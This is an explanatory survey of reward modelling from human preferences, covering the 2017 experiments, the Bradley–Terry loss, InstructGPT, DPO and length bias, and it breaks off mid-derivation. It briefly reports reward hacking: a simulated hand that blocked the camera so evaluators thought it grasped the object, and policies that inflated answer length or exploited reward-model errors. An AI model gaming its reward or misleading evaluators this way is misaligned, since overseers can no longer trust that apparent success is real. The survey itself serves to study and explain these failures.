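# Reward modelling from human preferences: generality, scalability and alignment with human intent

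## What is a reward model, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a question and an answer, or a short stretch of behaviour by a robot or game-playing program, and returns a single number estimating how people would judge the answer or behaviour. Developers train the network on the choices people make between pairs of answers. They then use its score in place of human judgement to train another AI system, which may produce far more answers than anyone could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have used it to turn programs that continue text into assistants that answer questions.

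### Policy, reward and the missing formula

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In the video game Pong, the situation is the screen and the actions are joystick moves. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability of giving the answer y. Training searches for the policy with the highest average reward r(x, y), so it does not select for anything that r leaves out.

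In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but outside games somebody has to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers brought the method to modern neural networks, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of pixels and joint angles. A designer can write a simpler reward that roughly tracks the goal, but training may then produce behaviour that satisfies this reward without achieving the goal.

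Even when a reward can be written as a formula, the formula can be a poor one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, includes a hand-written reward for making a one-legged simulated robot do a backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, backward motion and the effort of the joints. The researchers spent two hours on this formula. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from a person's choices between video clips. Making those choices took the person under an hour.

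Text quality is even harder to express as a formula. BLEU, for example, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that such automatic measures produce degenerate results when developers optimise them directly. A good answer to a question about a tax form has to be correct and suit the person asking, who may have described the problem wrongly. Most people would recognise such an answer, but their understanding of what makes it good is implicit, and no one has written it out as a function of the text.

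### Why people compare

People who cannot write a goal down can still demonstrate it, grade attempts at it, or choose between attempts.

A program can copy a demonstration directly, or infer from it the reward the demonstrator seems to pursue. Both methods need someone who can do the task, and no human can show a four-legged robot how to move its joints. Leike and colleagues argue that demonstrations also tend to keep performance near the demonstrator's level. Demonstrations can still help, though. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined them with human preferences on nine Atari games and beat plain imitation in seven.

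People can be more accurate when they compare two items than when they grade each one, even though grades can carry more information. A mark out of 100 can take a hundred values where a comparison takes two, and anyone who has the marks can work out the comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the two methods on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with seven tasks and 100 people for each. Some people gave numbers, while others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The study then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. For distances between cities, people who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time, while the converted estimates were wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and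 18%.

The gap was much smaller for assessing advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a piece of writing, where the errors were 29% and 31%. Taglines have no true score, so "error" there meant disagreement between people. Comparing was faster on all seven tasks, although some of the time saved probably comes from the format, because questions shown in pairs call for fewer answers.

Because each comparison carries so little information, Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparisons are more accurate than scores. Suppose people make n judgements spread evenly over d items. If they give scores whose noise has variance σ², the best achievable squared error per item is dσ²/n. If they compare items instead, the error shrinks with n in the same way, but the variance of the comparisons replaces σ², and the error is multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are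 in quality. Comparisons are therefore more accurate only when their noise is low enough to offset that factor.

Later evidence mostly favours comparing over rating. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. On a scale where 1 means all experts produce the same ranking, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings from 1 to 5. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons still had the advantage when the researchers equalised the counts. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people who judged image captions found comparing more natural than rating and were slightly quicker at it, despite having about twice as much to read.

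Comparing two paintings shows which is better, but not whether either is good. Zhao and colleagues needed a few ratings with strong agreement to fix an absolute scale. Without them, the average gap between two methods of turning comparisons into scores grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points. Comparisons of text have the same limitation. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

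### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that could handle tasks people can recognise but not necessarily perform, learn from non-experts, scale to large problems, and need little human feedback. Reinforcement learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could watch and grade. To limit the feedback needed, people judged a small sample of that experience, and a network extended their judgements to the rest.

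Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in a simulator and changed to raise the reward that the network predicted. The software occasionally showed an annotator two clips of the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and the annotator picked the better one, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell". The network adjusted to fit the choices so far, on the assumption that the chance of preferring a clip depends on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. To save the annotators work, the researchers trained several copies of the network and asked about the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

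On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as one trained with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where the researchers used 5,500 comparisons. The policy learned substantially on most of the games and beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro. Annotators there rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from before it could pass a car. Annotators spent 3 to 5 seconds on each pair, or between half an hour and five hours per task, and saw less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The researchers estimated that each Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

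The backflip is the better-known result, and arguably the more important one, because the simulator had no backflip reward for the reward model to recover. Training took 900 comparisons and about 70 hours of simulated experience. With similar effort, the researchers taught another robot to move forward on one leg and taught the Enduro policy to stay level with other cars, although the aim of the game is to pass them.

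The method met its aim of reducing the human feedback needed, although in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's own post on the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) still thought that hundreds or thousands of clip pairs would be too many for real-world problems. The evidence that non-experts can do the teaching is weaker than it looks. Contractors did most of the labelling on the standard tasks, but their instructions stated the goal. They were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", which for the one-legged robot meant movement to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. For the backflip and the other new behaviours, which had no predefined reward, the researchers did the labelling themselves. Each result with human labels also comes from a single training run.

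In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not learn to score, so the ball went back and forth in endless identical volleys. The reward network had been trained only on comparisons of early, clumsy play. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no annotator had judged. The network overestimated the reward for some of them, and training pushed the policy towards those situations. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people mark such behaviour down, and the researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

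Continuing feedback helps only if the annotator can see what is wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera. Evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick lines in the scene to make depth visible.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

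A year later Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, turned the technique into a research programme for creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They proposed splitting the problem in two: a reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and the agent then learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

Separating the reward model from the policy has practical advantages. The user doesn't have to comment on every action, or know which of a thousand earlier moves led to a win, because the learning algorithm works that out. Developers can switch to a stronger learning algorithm and keep the same reward model. They can also check separately whether the reward model has the right goal and whether the policy pursues it, which is impossible when a single network contains both the goal and the policy.

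The programme rests on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn user intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues support this by observing that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. The analogy is loose. People largely agree about which animals are cats, and photographs of cats do not change in response to the classifier, whereas a policy in training does change in response to its reward model, as the Pong volleys showed.

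They also argue that if any behaviour is acceptable, some reward function leads to it, a trivial example being the function that rewards only acceptable behaviour. They concede that this doesn't show whether a network can represent that function, learn it from a feasible amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If it holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues compare this to a problem in computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that yes-or-no answers are an exception, because they are as hard to check as to produce unless they come with an explanation. People may also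 be unable to evaluate machine code, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, without help. For such work, Leike and colleagues propose that AI systems trained on simpler tasks should help people evaluate.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (Leike et al., 2018) looks for a solution that is scalable, economical and pragmatic. It should keep working for systems with superhuman performance across many domains, and be economical enough that nobody has an incentive to skip it. Because complete trust is out of reach, the paper sets the reasonable standard that new systems be more aligned than current ones. It considers only one agent and one user, and sets aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade one person's against another's. The paper claims that reward modelling works for any set of preferences, given enough feedback. Limiting a technical paper to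 one user is fair, but a chatbot has millions of users, and their intentions differ.

### Generality, scalability and alignment with intent

With language models, the annotator sees a prompt and two answers instead of two video clips. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. Collecting this data has also become more expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000. Whether the method achieves what its designers hoped for depends on three properties, each of which needs a testable definition.

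Generality is how well a reward model ranks answers when the tasks, people or answers differ from those it was trained on. A tester can leave a whole subject, a group of annotators or the output of one system out of the training data, then count how often the reward model ranks the preferred answer of a pair higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The most informative figure is how far the model's accuracy drops from its level on familiar material.

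Scalability is how well a reward modelling method keeps working when models, data and task difficulty grow faster than human effort. It can be measured by how many more hours of human work are needed to keep the reward model equally accurate as tasks get harder or the policy becomes more capable. A method that needs ten times the labour each time difficulty doubles may work well today but scales poorly.

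A reward model is aligned with human intent if it favours the answers that the people it serves would want if they understood those answers and their consequences. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs does not measure this, because those pairs record quick choices. A better test compares the model's scores with the judgments of people who have had time, tools and expert knowledge, or with outcomes that become known later. The test should also use answers from a policy already trained against the reward model, because training pushes the policy towards answers the reward model overrates.

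There are reasons to expect generality, scalability and alignment with human intent to conflict. Careful judgement brings labels closer to intent, but it takes hours and is harder to scale than quick judgement. Short clips kept labour cheap in the 2017 experiments, but the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because such short clips were confusing to judge. Broader coverage also brings in people who disagree, and their judgements have to be combined into a single score. In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue formally that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values, stay computationally tractable and remain robust to manipulation and changed conditions, because the work required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. These properties only partly match generality,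 scalability and alignment with intent. For example, they count a system as representative if it gets the population's average valuation right, which it could do while serving a minority badly. Their argument also concerns very large populations and very strict error limits, so it does not establish how severe the trade-offs are under the looser standards that a working system might accept.

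## How is a reward model trained from pairwise comparisons?

Researchers at OpenAI worked out most of the details of reward modelling for language models in two projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used the method to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to requests of almost any kind and produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Language models have changed a great deal since, but Lambert still teaches the same loss (the quantity that training minimises) as the default.

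### Collecting the preference pairs

The choice of prompts limits what a reward model can learn to judge. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts, roughly two-thirds of them about relationships. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,207 prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of these while trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, and annotators wrote the rest. The researchers put all of each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so their tests measured performance on requests from new customers. More than 96% of the data was in English.

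A reward model has to rank the kind of answers the policy will produce, so developers take most answers from their own models. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and Reddit users. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, plus some policies already trained with reinforcement learning. A team can repeat the cycle with answers from its newest policy to guard against the failure in Pong, where the reward network was trained only on early play.

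For the summaries, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant before reading the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of paid work. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers thought were poor, so this time the researchers trained the annotators, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. As intended, the labels therefore reflect the researchers' idea of a good summary.

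InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers discarded ties. These totals overstate how much information the rankings contain, because an annotator who has placed A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the network overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text repeatedly. Grouping all the pairs from one prompt together in training prevented the overfitting, and the network also had to process each answer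 only once.

The written instructions given to annotators also shape the labels. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to evaluate the finished policy.

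### From language model to scorer

To train a reward model, developers usually start with a language model, which already represents a great deal about language and the world, and change its last layer.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the tokens it has read into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into a score for every token that might come next. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that has a single output. In Stiennon and colleagues' model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the hidden state had 4,096 numbers, and the new layer multiplied each by a weight and added the results. The new layer's weights start out random. In the usual arrangement, Lambert writes, the network reads the prompt and the whole answer and computes the score from the hidden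 state at the final token.

A smaller reward model is sometimes the better choice. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the choices more closely, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it required much more compute.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

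The new layer's output has no meaning until training links it to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

Suppose that every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

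P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A network's output can be negative, so developers treat the score r as the logarithm of the strength and write p = eʳ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power r_A then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

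A reward model computes r from the text of the prompt and the answer, rather than estimating a separate strength for each answer as one would for each competitor in a tournament. It can therefore score answers that nobody has compared.

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximising into minimising. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

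loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

If a reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, so it gives the first answer a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 of winning. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. A less likely choice also produces a larger correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.27 in the first case, where the update widens the gap, and 0.73 in the second, where it narrows the gap.

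If 100 annotators judge this pair and 73 choose the first answer, the average loss over their labels is 0.58, and no other score difference would make it lower. The network can thus learn from disagreement how far apart two answers are. Real datasets usually have only one label per pair, so the network has to learn this from similar pairs. If the vote were unanimous, no score difference would be best, because a wider gap would always lower the loss.

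That is one way repeated training on the same pairs can go wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that several passes quickly led to overfitting, and Lambert describes a single pass as the most common practice. A single pass may be too cautious as a general rule. In *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of these models under controlled conditions, and eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

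### Why only differences count

If we add 5 to both scores in the example, they become 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The choices therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. For example, the loss would stay the same if we added 5 to the score of every answer about tax and subtracted 3 from the score of every answer about poetry. So if a tax answer scores 3 and a poem scores 1, that isn't evidence that people would think the tax answer better of its kind. The offset the network gives each prompt comes from its design and the course of training. The data do constrain the size of the differences between scores, because doubling all the scores would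 change the predicted probabilities.

Both OpenAI teams fixed the overall level of the scores by convention after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the annotators' demonstrations. This makes the scores easier to handle and doesn't change which policy is best. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that two reward functions give the same preference probabilities if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and that they lead to the same best policy under the training objective described next.

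### Training the policy

The policy starts as a copy of a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the complete answer. Both teams trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

They did not maximise the score alone. For an answer y to a prompt x, the reward was

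R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In Stiennon and colleagues' main runs β was 0.05, so an answer that the policy had made 100 times more likely lost 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23 points. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer. It also keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, although a policy that trains hard enough can still raise the score while its answers get worse.

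The results made the method standard. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, to the Reddit users' summaries 43% of the time. For InstructGPT, annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. These comparisons show that the policies pleased people like the annotators, which is what the reward model had learned to predict.

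### How accurate can a reward model be?

Annotators often disagree, which complicates any measure of a reward model's accuracy. In the summary project, two annotators chose the same summary 72% of the time. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs.

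Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward model worked for annotators whose choices were not in its training data. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The drop is small, but all the annotators had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test does not show how well a reward model trained on one group would work for a group with different values.

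An accuracy of 72.4% should be compared with the best that any model could achieve, which is below 100% when annotators disagree. Suppose a share m of annotators would choose the more popular answer in a given pair. A perfect model always picks that answer, so it matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability m. Two annotators agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other, which happens with probability m² + (1 − m)².

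If m is the same for every pair, agreement of 72.6% means that m is 83.6%, and a perfect model would score 83.6%. But agreement would also be 72.6% if annotators were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, and then no model could score above 72.6%. If annotators judge independently, the ceiling for InstructGPT's reward model lies between these two figures, so the model may have been close to the ceiling or as much as 11 points below it.

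Collecting several labels for the same pair would help with both measuring accuracy and training. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one label for most pairs, so that the same labour would cover more pairs. Labels that annotators had marked as uncertain were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

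Accuracy also depends on how similar the answers are. When the summaries came from a small model trained on demonstrations, annotators agreed with one another on 69% of pairs, and the larger reward model agreed with them on 71%. When both summaries came from the policy trained with human feedback, the figures fell to 60% and 62%, probably because two summaries from a better policy are harder to tell apart. Some disagreement could also be resolved through discussion. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

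A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary pairs can hide odd mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues took good summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, so that the wrong person did what the post described. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

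### When no set of scores fits the choices

So far we have assumed that each answer has a strength and that choices follow from it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar drop this assumption in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). They start from the observed probability that people choose one answer over the other, for each pair in the data, and ask when a single score per answer can reproduce these probabilities.

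A set of scores can fit the comparisons exactly only if each answer can be given a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair in the data. Suppose that A beats B two times in three, odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C equally often. The odds of A beating C must then be 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, which means A wins 80% of the time. If people choose A over C only 70% of the time, no set of scores will fit all three results, even though the results are consistent with ranking A first, B second and C third.

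Fang and colleagues make the same point by counting. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and each pair could have its own preference probability, but nine scores have only eight independent differences to match all 36 probabilities.

Pukdee and colleagues also relate the condition to how developers collect their data. If the chosen and rejected answers for a prompt are drawn independently, scores that fit always exist. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones. Some developers create pairs by editing a poor answer into a better one, which makes the two closely dependent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data, although dependent pairs can still satisfy the condition. They also concede that independence is hard to test on real text.

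Training returns scores even when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the observed preference probabilities and the predicted ones. Minimising it therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry fit, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. In their test on artificial preferences with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they were designed not to. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the extra error came from the model's form and more data would not have removed it.

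A cycle is the clearest failure. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, and that annotators see every pair equally often. For the best fit, the wins the model predicts for each answer have to match the wins it had. A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B and one-third of those with C, so its two probabilities add up to 1:

σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

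The same equation holds for B and C. Equal scores satisfy all three equations because they make each probability 0.5, and the shape of the loss rules out any solution with unequal scores. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, with an average loss of 0.69. A table that stored the three preferences would have a loss of 0.64 and guess right two times in three.

Such a cycle can arise even when each annotator is consistent. Three annotators who rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce these numbers. Equal scores are reasonable here, because each answer wins half of its comparisons.

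The result is worse if annotators never compare A with C. The fitted model then puts A above B and B above C, with odds of 2 to 1 each, so it predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time. People would actually choose A only 33% of the time, but the training data contain no evidence of this.

Researchers still use the Bradley–Terry model despite these objections, partly because reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise, and a table of pairwise preferences does not supply one. Fang and colleagues add a statistical reason. Among models that match each competitor's average results, the Bradley–Terry model has the greatest total entropy, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond those averages. They compare its role to that of the bell curve.

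### Margin and connectivity

Even if suitable scores exist, there may be too few comparisons to find them. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how quickly a model learns to order answers correctly.

The margin is the difference between the true scores of two answers. The larger it is, the larger the errors in the estimated scores must be to put the answers in the wrong order.

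Connectivity describes how well the compared pairs link the answers that the model will have to rank. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, the data cannot show whether A is better than C. A network can fill in some gaps because it gives related texts related scores. The formal definition therefore considers only scoring functions that the network could learn. Connectivity is high if any two of these functions that differ on the test answers must also differ noticeably on the training pairs, so that the annotators' choices can distinguish them.

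The two properties combine in a guarantee. For any margin k, accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of k or more) − D × C / (k² × λ)

Here λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C increases with the network's flexibility and decreases with the number of comparisons. Because k is squared, halving the distance between answers that the reward model must separate quadruples the connectivity needed for the same guarantee.

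In simulations, the choice of rejected answers had a large effect. Connectivity fell when the rejected answers were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and could still be poor when it was high.

Pukdee and colleagues then trained four reward models on real data, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. For each model, they trained a new output layer on a fixed language model. They tested all four on the same general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset.

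| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so their pairs are less relevant to general requests. Both had larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity, and the reward models trained on them were less accurate. UltraFeedback produced the most accurate model and had the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, but it also matched the test data. These results fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and its model was no less accurate, and because the test labels came from another reward model instead of from people. In practice, developers can estimate connectivity in advance but not the true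 margin, which depends on the scores they are trying to learn.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without training a separate reward model. It starts from the same goal of a high reward with a KL penalty. The policy that best meets this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), so answers with higher rewards gain probability relative to the rest. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term would take a great deal of computation, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Developers can therefore put β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] into the loss in place of the score and train the policy directly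 on the annotators' choices. The reward model is then implicit in the policy, and an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to give it. This avoids reinforcement learning, and in the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. PPO can still do better, as it did in Malik and colleagues' best run against a comparable DPO model trained on the same preference data. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so if it were trained on the three-answer cycle, the policy would go on giving A, B and C in the same proportions as before.

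## What do people's choices between two answers leave out of what they intend?

A reward model can learn the wrong goal even from annotators who can judge both answers correctly. Answers they cannot check are a separate problem.

A reward model's errors can come from the annotators' choices, the data or the way the model is fitted to the data. An annotator in a hurry may choose the longer of two answers because it looks thorough, or the one that sounds more confident, has tidier formatting or flatters the user. Even if a careful annotator picks the correct answer every time, the data will link length with winning if correct answers also tend to be longer. During fitting, the model may come to rely heavily on length even when longer answers win only slightly more than half the time, because length is easier to detect than truth. The resulting reward models can look alike because they all overrate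 long answers, but better instructions to annotators would correct only the careless choices.

### How much of the gain is length?

The standard measurements are from 2023 and used models that are now very weak. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three public datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter language model. PPO made the answers longer on all three. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

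The researchers measured how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the trained policy with the starting policy inside each bin. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would earn more reward within the bins. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from within the bins.

| Dataset | Source of labels | How often the longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
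|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | Automatic | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for writing answers close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred this length-only policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy scored one point higher than the policy trained on the learned reward.

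AI judges may also like long answers, which could explain the length-trained policy's results. But when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens against 118). Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with fuller descriptions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the reward models contributed little beyond length than that the answers did not really improve.

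The table also suggests that much of the problem arose in training the reward model. On WebGPT the longer answer won only 55.7% of the comparisons, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. The researchers tracked how confident the model was about each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs it had almost no confidence either way. Where it was confident and right, the longer answer had usually won, and its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. The model seems to have learned mostly from a small number of easy pairs.

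Newer reward models also tend to favour longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard Bradley–Terry model on data with no explicit preference for length and still found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. But the same paper also casts doubt on the idea that RLHF needs longer answers to make progress. When the reward was rescaled to account for length, the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average answer grew by only seven tokens.

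### When length and correctness come apart

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the problem in the terms of a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. A reward model has to predict the outcome of treatments that nobody has received, such as one of those answers cut to half its length. Causal misidentification occurs when the model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the real reason for people's choices. The training data need to include every combination of the relevant features to rule this out. If those features are length and correctness, the data need long correct answers, short correct ones, long wrong ones and short wrong ones.

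Suppose that each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer and that annotators always choose the correct one. In 90% of the training pairs, the correct answer is also the longer. The network can measure length exactly, but it recognises the correct answer only 70% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with length. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss then gives each clue a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

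length: log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

apparent correctness: log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

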